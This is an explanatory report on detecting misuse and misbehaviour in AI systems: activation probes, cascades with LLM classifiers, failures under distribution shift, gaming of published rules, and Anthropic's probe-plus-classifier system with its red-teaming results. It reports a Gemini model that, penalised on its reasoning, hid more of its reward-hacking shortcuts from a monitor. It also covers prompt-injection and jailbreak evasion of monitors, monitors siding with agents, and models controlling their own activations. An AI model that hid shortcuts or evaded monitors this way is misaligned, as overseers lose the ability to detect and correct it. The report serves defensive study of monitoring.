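| Short security questions | 11.4 | 16.8 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Security talk over several turns | 8.2 | 75.4 | 11.5 | 19.7 |
| **Weighted error** | 6.2 | 8.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

Using the highest running average eliminated most of the misses, but the probe then flagged 75% of the harmless conversations about security. There were probably only 61 of these conversations, because all the published rates for them are multiples of 1/61. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 63% to 85%. The highest running average also had a higher weighted error than the plain average.

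The ten-token probe largely fixed both faults, even though it was not trained on long prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, with the probe missing 1.3% of the attacks in long prompts and flagging 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. However, training cost 22 times as much because the activations did not fit in the chips' memory. Both probes still missed more than a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns and more than a third of the rewritten attacks.

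AlphaEvolve, an AI system that repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores, also tried about 2,500 probe designs. The best had a weighted error of 2.5%, about the same as the ten-token probe.

In Kramár and colleagues' results table, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a weighted error of 2.04% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.21%, both lower than the 2.38% of the best probe, which was trained on long prompts. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, but they contradict the paper's claim that one of its probes outperforms all the language models tested. The probes did beat the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had a weighted error of 3.71% and missed 55% of the attacks in long prompts.

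### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

McKenzie and colleagues had a language model check only the cases where their probe was least certain, an arrangement researchers call a cascade. Kramár and colleagues built a cascade whose probe has two thresholds. The probe passes prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. Gemini decides on the prompts in between.

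The best cascade of the ten-token probe and Flash had a lower weighted error than either alone, which is possible because the probe is sometimes right about clear cases that Flash gets wrong. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model, and the researchers estimate that a cascade can beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of Flash's cost. The best cascade passes 8% of prompts to Flash according to the paper's main text, but about 3% according to an appendix. Cascades with Flash did better than cascades with the more expensive Pro at every level of cost.

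The cascade's advantage is uncertain because the error bars overlap. The researchers also found the best cascade by trying many thresholds and plotting the results on the test data, which tends to overstate its performance.

A cascade can't catch attacks that the probe confidently passes. If 20% of attacks score below the lower threshold, the cascade can catch at most 80%, however good the language model is. A plain averaging probe would be a poor first stage for long prompts because an attack in a long prompt scores almost exactly like harmless code. The language model would receive the attack only if it also received nearly all the harmless long prompts.

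### Harmful prompts from new sources

Probes can also fail on short prompts from a new source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) collected 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, two of which were similar enough to merge. Some prompts contained jailbreaks or other harmful requests. Others contained prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material an agent reads, such as an email, to make it do something its user did not ask for.

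Fomin trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the AUROC was 0.996. Fomin then trained a probe on all the datasets except one, tested it on that one, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUROC over all the held-out prompts was 0.912. On three other models, the AUROC dropped by between 8 and 17 points.

At a threshold of 0.5, the results varied greatly between datasets. Some of those for Llama were:

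| Held-out dataset | Content | Result |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Instructions hidden in the output of an agent's tools | 98.9% caught |
| AdvBench | Direct harmful requests | 90.8% caught |
| LLMail | Instructions hidden in emails | 71.4% caught |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with added context | 42.8% caught |
| Dolly | Ordinary instructions and questions | 0.4% false alarms |
| Enron | Emails from a company | 17.4% false alarms |

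The probe can learn to recognise datasets instead of harm. Eleven of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe could classify an Enron email correctly just by recognising its source. Fomin found that a separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the activations 89% of the time. But this can't fully explain the fall in accuracy, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that mixed harmful and harmless prompts. Seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, raised accuracy by at most 0.7 points.

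The linear probe carried over better to held-out datasets than a small neural network on the same activations, whose AUROC there was 0.841. This fits Lin and colleagues' idea that simpler predictors can lose less performance when conditions change. In the Gemini results, however, the more elaborate probes performed better on long prompts.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple probes on only one harmful and one harmless dataset. On new prompts from the same two datasets, the probes were right at least 98.8% of the time. On HarmBench, they caught between 0% and 30.5% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and the training data.

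Wang and colleagues tested what their probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something harmless, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these requests. When GPT-4o also reworded the harmless requests, the probes flagged at most 17% of them. The probes had evidently learned the typical phrasing of the harmful dataset. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process.

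A high AUROC can hide this kind of mistake if the test lacks suitable harmless examples. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, tested a probe for prompt injections in screenshots of web pages. They added a banner with a malicious instruction to some of the screenshots, and the probe told these from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.998. They then used the same probe on other banners in the same places:

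| Banner | AUROC against unaltered screenshots | AUROC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled letters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe mostly detected that a banner with text was present. It could not distinguish malicious instructions from gibberish, although it had some success distinguishing them from harmless ones. The test used only 20 malicious banners, so the score of 0.489 is compatible with a true value from 0.33 to 0.65.

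### Probes that transferred well

Larger and more varied training data gave much better results in detecting prompt injections. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, messaging, banking and travel tasks while some tools return hidden instructions. The probe had to detect any such instruction in the latest tool result, even if the agent did not obey it.

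The researchers combined the four kinds of task with six kinds of attack and four sets of instructions for the agent. They trained linear probes on eight of the combinations and tested them on 16 in which the task, the attack and the agent's instructions were all new. Across eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the AUROCs ranged from 0.934 to 0.979. Training on just one combination gave an AUROC of 0.944 for GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters.

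Dong and colleagues also tested a probe on Qwen3-8B with data from two other benchmarks, and it scored 0.965. A probe trained in English scored 0.940 on a Chinese version of AgentDojo, and one trained in Chinese scored 0.953 on the English version. When the researchers fed other models' transcripts through Qwen3-8B, its probe did about as well as those models' own probes. A company could therefore use a small open model to monitor an agent whose activations it can't access.

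The probes were also useful at a fixed threshold. Whenever the score went above 0.5, the researchers began the agent's reasoning with a short warning about prompt injections. On difficult banking and travel tasks, which were not in the training data, this cut the attack success rate on Qwen3.5-27B from 34.6% to zero. When there were no attacks, the model completed 89.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 92.4% without the probe and 82.4% when it received the warning at every step.

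Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found a way to move a probe from one model to another. An ordinary probe can't be moved because activation number 3,012 means something different in each model, and some models have more activations than others. Bakker and Louizos therefore describe each text by how similar its activations are to those of a few hundred fixed example texts, called anchors. If *u* is the list of a text's activations from all layers and *v* is the list for an anchor, their angle is

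angle = arccos(*u*·*v* / (|*u*| |*v*|))

where |*u*| is the length of *u*, the square root of the sum of its squared activations. With 300 anchors, each text becomes 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. If two models arrange the same texts in a similar pattern, the angles will be similar even when the activations themselves are not. The probe is a weighted sum of these angles. A developer who changes models has to run the anchors through the new one, but doesn't need any new labels.

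One task was to predict, after a model had written 128 tokens, whether its answer to a maths problem would be right. The researchers trained probes on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and tested them on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. The anchored probes had an average AUROC of 0.753, compared with 0.630 for ordinary probes. When both the model and the problems differed from those used in training, the anchored probes reached 0.705.

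Anchors did not help with every shift. Bakker and Louizos tested whether probes that predict unsafe replies transfer between two collections of prompts on the same model. The average score was 0.779 with anchors and 0.783 without. Maths probes trained on other models and applied to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored about 0.52, barely better than guessing, while probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached 0.79. Its activations therefore contained the information, but not in a form that a probe from another model could use.

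### Why the studies disagree

The studies changed the data in very different ways. Dong and colleagues changed the tasks and attacks, but every positive case was still an instruction inside a tool's output. Their positive and negative cases also came from the same sort of agent run, so recognising the benchmark did not reveal the answer. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, a probe could succeed in training just by telling two datasets apart. Only the Gemini probes were tested on prompts hundreds of times longer than most of those they were trained on.

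The studies also reported different performance measures. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same while a fixed threshold stops working. Suppose a probe's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −2 for harmless texts and 2 for harmful ones. With a threshold of 0, the probe catches 98% of the harmful texts. If every text from a new source scores 3 points lower, the AUROC is still 0.998, but the probe catches only 16% of the harmful texts.

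Dong and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe on Qwen3.5-2B that detects new prompt injections in AgentDojo, while Fomin reports that a probe on the same model caught none of the injections in InjecAgent at a threshold of 0.5. The fixed threshold may explain part of this contrast, and so may the probes' different training data.

One of the probes that Wang and colleagues trained on Gemma 3 27B flagged 16.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 20.8% of the harmless prompts in Dolly. At that threshold, it did worse than flagging prompts at random, which a badly placed threshold alone can't explain.

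AUROCs may be too favourable if researchers use the test data to make choices. For example, Dong and colleagues report results from the layer that did best on the held-out combinations, but a developer could not know in advance which layer that would be. Bakker and Louizos found that moving a probe to another model reduced its catch rate at a 10% false alarm rate more than it reduced its AUROC.

The ranking of monitors also depends on how the researchers weigh errors. Kramár and colleagues repeated their comparison with the weight of a missed attack cut from 5 to 1. The ten-token probe then had a weighted error of 0.88%, lower than Pro's 0.94% and Flash's 1.32%. The researchers could raise the probe's threshold to suit the new weights, but Flash and Pro gave only a yes or no, so they made the same errors as before. At the higher threshold, the probe missed 70% of the rewritten attacks, up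 from 42%.

### A test to run before relying on a monitor

Someone who is thinking of relying on a monitor can ask for a test with these steps, or run it on their own data:

1. **Hold out whole sources.** Train on some sources and test on others, including the lengths, languages and kinds of conversation expected in use. Hold out close relatives together. When Fomin removed one dataset of harmful requests at a time, the probe caught 71% of the requests in the missing dataset. When both such datasets were missing, it caught 45%.
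2. **Fix every choice in advance.** Choose the layer, the pooling method and the threshold without looking at the held-out sources. These choices can matter a great deal. Reading a different token near the end of each prompt raised Fomin's catch rate on HarmBench from 43% to 65% but lowered it on LLMail from 71% to 29%.
3. **Include harmless look-alikes.** For each kind of attack, add harmless texts with the same length, format and vocabulary, as Li and colleagues did with their banners.
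4. **Report the worst source.** Give the catch rate and the false alarm rate for each source separately, along with the number of examples.

On Llama, Fomin's probe correctly classified 82% of the prompts from held-out datasets. But it flagged only 43% of the requests in HarmBench, the entirely harmful dataset on which it did worst, and it also flagged 17% of the harmless Enron emails. HarmBench supplied 400 requests, so the 95% confidence interval for the 43% figure runs from 38% to 48%. With only 20 requests, the interval would have run from about 24% to 64%, and bad luck could have explained part of the low figure.

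A poor result on one source of data need not rule out the monitor. A few dozen labelled examples from the new setting may be enough to improve it, as McKenzie and colleagues found. A developer can also limit what the monitor is used for. The plain linear probe for Gemini caught 86% of short attacks, so it could help screen short prompts if another monitor checked the long ones.

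## When people or models adapt to the monitor

The tests on new data used texts that nobody had written with the monitor in mind, such as the Enron emails that Fomin's probe flagged. But once a monitor is in use, the people it monitors may change their behavior because of it.

Ordinary distribution shift has causes outside the monitor, such as a new group of users. A developer can retrain the monitor on examples from the new setting and expect it to work until something else changes. When people adapt to the monitor, they can adapt again after it is retrained. Ordinary shifts, such as a new language or longer prompts, may raise or lower the monitor's scores, but people who want to avoid a flag will keep only the changes that lower them.

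### Measures that become targets

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it as a means of control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply "Goodhart's law" to any measure that becomes a target. In the same decade, the psychologist Donald Campbell observed that the more a social statistic matters for decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to measure. One of his examples was school tests, whose scores are a reasonable guide to what pupils know while teachers aim at general competence. If the scores become the goal, they are no longer a good guide, and the teaching suffers too.

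*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of a very simple predictor. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, so in theory a school could use it to choose pupils. But books are cheap, and parents who knew the rule could fill an attic with unread books.

Some targets remain more informative than this when people adapt to them. Students who know an exam matters may prepare by learning the subject, so their scores still measure knowledge. How much adaptation damages a rule depends on how hard it is for people to change its inputs without changing what those inputs represent.

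### The cost of faking

Hardt and colleagues describe the problem as a game between two players. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting inputs. The Contestant knows the rule and may alter his input before the Jury applies it, but each alteration reduces his payoff. The Jury wants its decisions to be right about the original inputs, and the Contestant wants to be accepted without losing too much of that payoff. For a monitor, the developer is the Jury, the user is the Contestant, and acceptance means that the monitor raises no flag.

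The Contestant will alter his input whenever acceptance is worth more than the alteration costs. Suppose that a college accepts applicants who score 6 or more on a test, and that 6 really is the level a student needs. Acceptance is worth 1, and each point costs 2 to fake. Everyone less than half a point below the threshold will then fake the difference. The college could respond by raising the threshold to 6.5:

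| Honest score | Threshold of 6 | Threshold of 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | Stays out | Stays out |
| 5.7 | Pays 0.6 to fake 0.3 points and gets in | Would have to pay 1.6, so stays out |
| 6.2 | Gets in | Pays 0.6 to fake 0.3 points and gets in |
| 6.6 | Gets in | Gets in |

All four decisions are right at the higher threshold. But the qualified applicant with a score of 6.2 now has to fake a better one, and an equally qualified applicant who refuses to fake is rejected. Similarly, a stricter monitor may force a security researcher to reword a legitimate question. Smitha Milli and colleagues proved in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that, in this kind of model, any gain in accuracy from a stricter rule increases the burden on qualified people.

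The higher threshold works only because faking costs every applicant the same. If the cost differs between two groups, no single threshold is right for both. Suppose that some applicants can fake a point at a cost of 0.8 instead of 2, so they can gain up to 1.25 points. To keep out the unqualified ones among them, the college must raise the threshold to 7.25. Applicants whose cost is 2 per point then need an honest score above 6.75, so the college rejects those with honest scores between 6 and 6.75, even if they are willing to fake.

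Hardt and colleagues also worked out which rules hold up best. They assume that the cost of changing an input *x* into *y* has the form

cost = max(0, *g*(*y*) − *g*(*x*))

where *g* gives the expense of each possible input. In the school example, *g* is the price of all the books in the house. Under this assumption, the Jury can do as well as possible with a single threshold on *g*, however complicated the true difference between good and bad cases is. If two inputs have the same *g*, a Contestant can switch between them for nothing, so a rule gains nothing by treating them differently.

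A monitor is harder to evade if it relies on signs that people can't remove without giving up what they want. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spam message with a link to malware. The spammer can easily reword the message, but it won't serve its purpose without the link.

When costs don't have this form, finding a nearly optimal rule can take an impractical amount of computation. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, under a standard assumption, even finding a rule that no small change would improve can be too hard. Hardt and colleagues' method did beat a standard classifier at detecting spam reviews on Apontador, a Brazilian social network, even when there was little gaming and their cost estimates were wrong. However, they simulated the spammers' responses, so the test shows only that the method works if spammers behave roughly as modeled.

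### Disclosed rules in Kenya

People do respond to published rules. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula that decided who qualified for welfare programmes, and the resulting manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. This example comes from Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, who also ran an experiment in Kenya to measure how much accuracy a rule loses when people know it. (They have since renamed the study *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*; the figures here are from the 2020 version.)

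Kenyan lenders offer loans through smartphone apps that score applicants partly by how they use their phones. Björkegren and colleagues could not legally make loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use in a similar way and paid cash rewards. They recruited 1,557 people around Nairobi and asked them to keep the app for about 16 weeks.

In some weeks, participants had no reason to change their behaviour. In others, the app paid them to change one behaviour, such as three shillings (about three US cents) for each text they sent. The researchers compared these weeks to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. Outgoing calls were about 17 times as hard to change as outgoing texts. Someone at the 90th percentile found changing their behaviour 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th.

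The researchers used these costs to build a robust rule that allows for gaming in advance. Suppose that a rule gives *w* points for each unit of some behaviour, and that shifting the behaviour by *d* units costs a person ½*cd*². The last unit is worth faking as long as *w* is greater than *cd*, so the person stops at

*d* = *w* / *c*

and gains *w*² / *c* points. With *w* at 6 and *c* at 2, the person shifts by 3 units and gains 18 points. Halving the weight to 3 cuts the gain to 4.5 points, a quarter of what it was. A robust rule therefore puts less weight on whatever is cheap to fake, even if it predicts well.

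An ordinary rule for guessing income added 0.625 cents to the reward for each outgoing call and subtracted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. The robust rule kept most of the weight on outgoing calls (0.542 cents) but cut the weight on outgoing texts to 0.107 cents.

In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to people whose phone use looked like that of, for example, a high earner. The researchers randomly assigned each person an ordinary or a robust rule, and either kept the rule secret or showed its weights along with a calculator. They used three targets: income, intelligence and overall phone activity. The typical errors in the rewards, which averaged about $3, were:

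| | Secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Robust rule | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Disclosure raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%. The disclosed robust rule had an error only 8% above that of the secret ordinary rule.

Simple three-feature rules were poor predictors of income and intelligence to begin with, explaining about 2% and less than 1% of the variation, though they explained 62% for phone activity. After disclosure, the ordinary income rule probably did worse than paying everyone the same amount. The groups were also small, with 216 to 252 weekly results each. People who knew the income rule tended to do what it rewarded, while those who didn't tended to do the opposite, making fewer calls and sending more texts, but none of these changes was large enough to rule out chance.

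### Spam filters and retraining

For decades, spammers have changed their messages to get past filters, and the filters' makers have had to respond. Early filters looked for particular words or senders, and later ones learned weights from word counts. Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues wrote in 2004 that a classifier's performance can fall quickly once adversaries learn to defeat it, and that the only remedy at the time was to keep rebuilding it by hand. They proposed working out the adversary's best response in advance, an early version of the approach that Hardt and colleagues took.

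The makers of many prediction systems keep their rules secret and retrain them regularly. Björkegren and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation they chose to show how badly it can go. An ordinary rule had a mean squared error of 0.27 before anyone adapted and 3,961 afterwards. The error fell to 626 after one retraining and about 4 after three, but took around 1,000 rounds to get close to the robust rule's 1.9. When each retraining used only the latest round of data, the rule's weights swung between high and low and never settled. The robust rule needs good estimates of how hard it is for people to change their behavior. With poor estimates its error was 10.8, still far below the ordinary rule's 3,961.

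Email remains usable partly because users report the spam that gets through, which gives filter makers a constant supply of new examples. A single missed message also usually does little harm. A developer who monitors for requests to build malware has neither advantage, because people who get what they wanted from a model have no reason to report it, and one miss could be serious.

### Transparency and secrecy

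Rudin argues for readable models on the assumption that the people who read them want to find and correct mistakes. But anyone who reads a keyword filter, whether to audit it or to get past it, can see at a glance what it will miss. Keeping the filter secret could conflict with European data protection law, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of some automated decisions.

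One reply is that publishing a rule loses little because secrecy protects it poorly. Hardt and colleagues point out that information about a classifier may leak, and that outsiders can often learn how it works from its decisions. Enforcement can also reveal a rule. In Chile, stricter enforcement of a ban on selling an endangered fish could help vendors learn how the checks worked and evade them more effectively.

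The reply is too strong, because secrecy had some value in Kenya, where the ordinary rule did better when people didn't know it. But the experiment's conditions favoured secrecy. It was short, and the researchers never tested a secret rule on someone who had already seen the disclosed rule for the same target, so it measured how well secrecy works before people learn the rule.

How quickly people adapt to a monitor depends on how many attempts they get and how soon they learn the result. A college applicant may get one decision a year, while a user whose prompt is blocked finds out at once and can send another. A company reveals less about its monitor if it reviews flagged conversations later and closes accounts instead of blocking single messages.

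Developers can benefit from secrecy without depending on it. The robust rule in Kenya did at least as well as the ordinary one while both were secret, and its performance fell less when people learned it. A company can also show its monitor to auditors bound to confidentiality and publish only the error rates they find. Björkegren and colleagues warn that a rule revealed to some people can spread to everyone, so confidential disclosure works better with a few auditors than with thousands of customers.

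The tradeoff between secrecy and accountability applies poorly to a linear probe. An auditor can learn almost nothing from the probe's weights, so keeping them secret barely reduces accountability. But weights that are hard to interpret also offer little protection, because people can learn from the probe's decisions without understanding them.

### Monitors as a training signal

A model can adapt to a monitor without knowing the monitor exists. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. If the developer reduces the reward whenever a monitor flags an attempt, the model can avoid the penalty by behaving well or by misbehaving in a way the monitor misses. Neither is penalised, so the penalty does not favour good behaviour over undetected misbehaviour.

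Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe an accidental case at Google. Google had meant to discourage a model from taking shortcuts, which earn a good grade without doing the task as intended. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning, where a monitor might look for signs of shortcuts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes:

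| Measure | Change over training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A monitor that counted suspicious terms would have shown a large improvement while the problem was getting worse. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, and the number grew by the same 26% as the associated features, it would have taken 126 by the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop therefore came mostly from the model using fewer suspicious terms, and much less from it mentioning fewer of its shortcuts.

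In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts at about the same rate throughout the run. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, although both findings come from small-scale training and Google did not use the affected run for any released model. Dragan and Popa cite the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

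Other training pressures may have a similar effect. Researchers at UK AISI trained two models that both learned to take shortcuts. They trained one with a common penalty for straying too far from the original model, and its reasoning no longer matched its behaviour. The reasoning of the other model, trained without the penalty, did match. With only two runs, the difference could have another cause, but it suggests that leaving the monitor out of training may not be enough to keep the reasoning informative.

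Training against a monitor can make it less useful even when the training works. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 100 of 1,000 attempts, and that the monitor catches 80 of them. The developer penalises the model for each flag until only five attempts in 1,000 set one off:

| | Caught | Missed | Total misbehaviour | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80% |
| After training, if the model now behaves well in the other 75 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 20% |
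| After training, if it has learned to avoid flags instead | 5 | 95 | 100 | 5% |

In the better case, training removed three-quarters of the misbehaviour, but most of what remains is the kind the monitor was always bad at detecting, while in the worse case training removed none. The developer sees five flags either way. The monitor's original catch rate of 80% no longer applies, and the absence of a flag is no longer independent evidence that the model behaves well.

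To tell the two cases apart, the developer needs evidence that was not used in training, such as a different monitor or a human review of attempts that the first monitor did not flag. A second monitor must also stay out of later training. Even using it to choose between finished models can make it less reliable. A developer who trains 20 versions and releases the one with the fewest flags will tend to pick a version whose faults the monitor misses, although this effect is much weaker than that of thousands of training steps.

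### Complex monitors under attack

A simple monitor can be at least as hard to defeat as a complex one. In the model that Hardt and colleagues use, a rule's strength depends on how hard its inputs are to fake. The best rule can be a single threshold, and a large neural network would be weak if it relied on signs that are easy to fake.

Complexity can help when it makes the inputs harder to fake. In Kenya, complex measures of phone use, such as how much the length of calls varied, were harder to manipulate than simple averages. A language-model monitor may have a similar advantage over one that counts words. Someone can change every word in a request for malware without changing its meaning, but a monitor that responds to the meaning could still catch it.

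Björkegren and colleagues cite economics research suggesting that linear rules hold up better when people respond to incentives. Some of the extra accuracy a complicated rule shows in ordinary tests may therefore disappear once people adapt. Language-model monitors may also follow instructions in the text they are checking, which a weighted sum can't do, or side with the agent under review, as one of METR's monitors did.

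*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the 25 open models tested could partly control their own activations when asked. This limits trust in both linear probes and more elaborate methods of reading activations, so making such a monitor more complex may offer little protection.

Few studies directly compare simple and complex monitors under attack. The Gemini probes ranged from much worse to somewhat better than the prompted language model at catching known jailbreaks, but people had written those jailbreaks to get around models' safety training, not these monitors. The results therefore don't show how well each monitor would work against attackers who had adapted to it. Red-teamers do adapt their attacks to the monitor, and they have found weaknesses in Anthropic's larger classifiers too.

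Some simple rules are hard to game because they check the harmful outcome itself. If a payment system refuses to let an agent spend more than 500 a day, the agent can't exceed the limit by wording its request differently. The rule can be public, and a model trained against it learns to stay within the limit, which is what the developer wanted. But this works only for harms that someone can define as exactly as a sum of money. When a request might be for malware or for a computer security class, a monitor has to judge from less direct signs, many of which people can easily change.

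## Deployed systems that combine probes with larger classifiers

AI companies that must judge requests by such indirect signs now often combine a simple monitor with a complex one. Anthropic has published the most detail about its system, which keeps some of its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange between a user and the model, and a larger classifier checks the small share that score high.

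### The work that led to it

The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, used one classifier to check each prompt and another to check the model's reply, with no probe. Language models wrote the training examples, following a "constitution" of rules about which content is allowed. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

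Later in 2025, Cunningham and colleagues looked for a monitor that needed less compute. They trained linear probes on about 70,000 artificial prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. Their best probes performed between two separate classifiers that used 2% and 9% as much compute as the monitored model. One of these probes used the highest value of a running average of its token scores. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest classifier they tried.

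They then put the running-average probe in front of their strongest classifier. This cut computation more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy, and at some settings the pair made fewer mistakes than the classifier alone. The researchers think the pair did better because the probe and the classifier made different errors, so the probe screened out many harmless prompts that the classifier would have flagged.

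No one had attacked these probes directly. The red-teamers' prompts in the test data came from attacks on other models with other safeguards. The researchers warned that probes might do worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model the attacker is manipulating.

### How the 2026 system scores an exchange

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the system that Anthropic built next, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It works in three steps:

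1. While the model writes its reply, the probe scores each token and keeps a running average of the scores.
2. If the average passes a threshold, which happens in about 5.5% of traffic, a second classifier scores the exchange. Anthropic fine-tuned this classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It reads the prompt and the reply together.
3. The system combines the two scores and refuses if the result is too high:

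final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores can be positive or negative. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. With a threshold of zero, the exchange would pass even though the probe's score marked it as suspicious.

The system can stop a reply partway through, so a single high-scoring token could cut off a harmless answer. To prevent this, the researchers average the probe's scores over 16 neighbouring tokens during training. If one token scores 20 and the other 15 score −2, the average is about −0.6, while sixteen tokens that each score 3 average 3, so only sustained evidence produces a high score. In use, the system keeps a running average for the same purpose, which requires storing only one number.

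Another problem is that each training label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score it token by token. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one of them may go on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving low scores to the opening of the harmful exchange. If half of such exchanges turned out to be harmful, training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 for the harmless opening.

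The researchers therefore weight the penalty at each token by the probe's own score there:

loss = Σ *w*ₜ × penaltyₜ, with *w*ₜ = e^(*z*ₜ) / Σ e^(*z*)

Here *z*ₜ is the smoothed score at token *t*, and the penalty is the usual one for logistic regression. Suppose the smoothed scores at three points in an exchange are −3, −3 and 2. The third point then gets 98.7% of the weight, and the loss is:

| Label of the exchange | Plain average of the penalties | Weighted loss |
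|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.07 | 0.17 |
| Harmless | 0.74 | 2.10 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe's high score at the end is correct, and the weighting nearly removes the penalty for its earlier low scores. If the exchange is harmless, the high score is a false alarm that would have stopped the reply, and the weighting almost triples the penalty.

The researchers tested these changes in a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, using about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public chatbot dataset. Smoothing and weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against a probe that used every layer of the model, and more succeeded against probes that used fewer layers.

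The probe did almost as well as the Haiku classifier and better than a classifier a third that size. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests, so it would have been a worse choice as the only monitor.

### The month of traffic and the red-teaming

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system on real Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, meaning that it scored exchanges but did not act on the scores. It flagged 0.05% of the exchanges.

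Anthropic also paid people to attack the system, with rewards of up to $35,000. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability. The researchers count a vulnerability as serious if it lets an attacker get answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. No attack got answers that detailed to all eight questions.

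The table compares this system with its predecessors. The 95% intervals follow from the counts if each attempt is independent:

| System | Computation | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per thousand (95% interval) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 (0.010–0.032) | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 (0.001–0.032) | 0.038% |
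| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 (0.003–0.021) | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 (0.0001–0.028) | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is the most certain result. The new system uses about a fortieth as much computation as the single exchange classifier and an eighth as much as the two-classifier cascade. The eightfold saving is easy to reconstruct. The older cascade used about 77% of its computation on its first stage, which the probe replaces with a step that needs almost no computation. The second stage used the other 23%, which falls to about 13% of the old total because the probe passes on 5.5% of traffic instead of 10%. The rest of the fortyfold saving came from the switch to a cascade, newer models and more efficient software.

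The evidence that the new system is harder to break is much weaker. The new system's interval overlaps those of all three predecessors. If it were as easy to break as the oldest system, there would still be about a 15% chance of the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two splitting at least this unevenly in its favour. The true uncertainty is larger, because one person's attempts are often variations on the same idea and so are not independent.

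Anthropic also changed the conditions between the campaigns. For the two cascades, it replaced four of the eight questions, gave the red-teamers sample questions with the grading criteria, and paid more for attacks that worked on every question. These changes probably helped the attackers, which would make the low count more impressive. But the systems also protected different Claude models. The low-compute system is unlikely to be much weaker than the oldest one, but the results don't establish that it is stronger.

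A universal jailbreak (one that works on most questions in a subject) may still exist even if red-teamers in a bounty program don't find one. No paid red-teamer got detailed answers to all eight questions from the two-classifier cascade, but experts working outside the bounty later found universal jailbreaks for it. They needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

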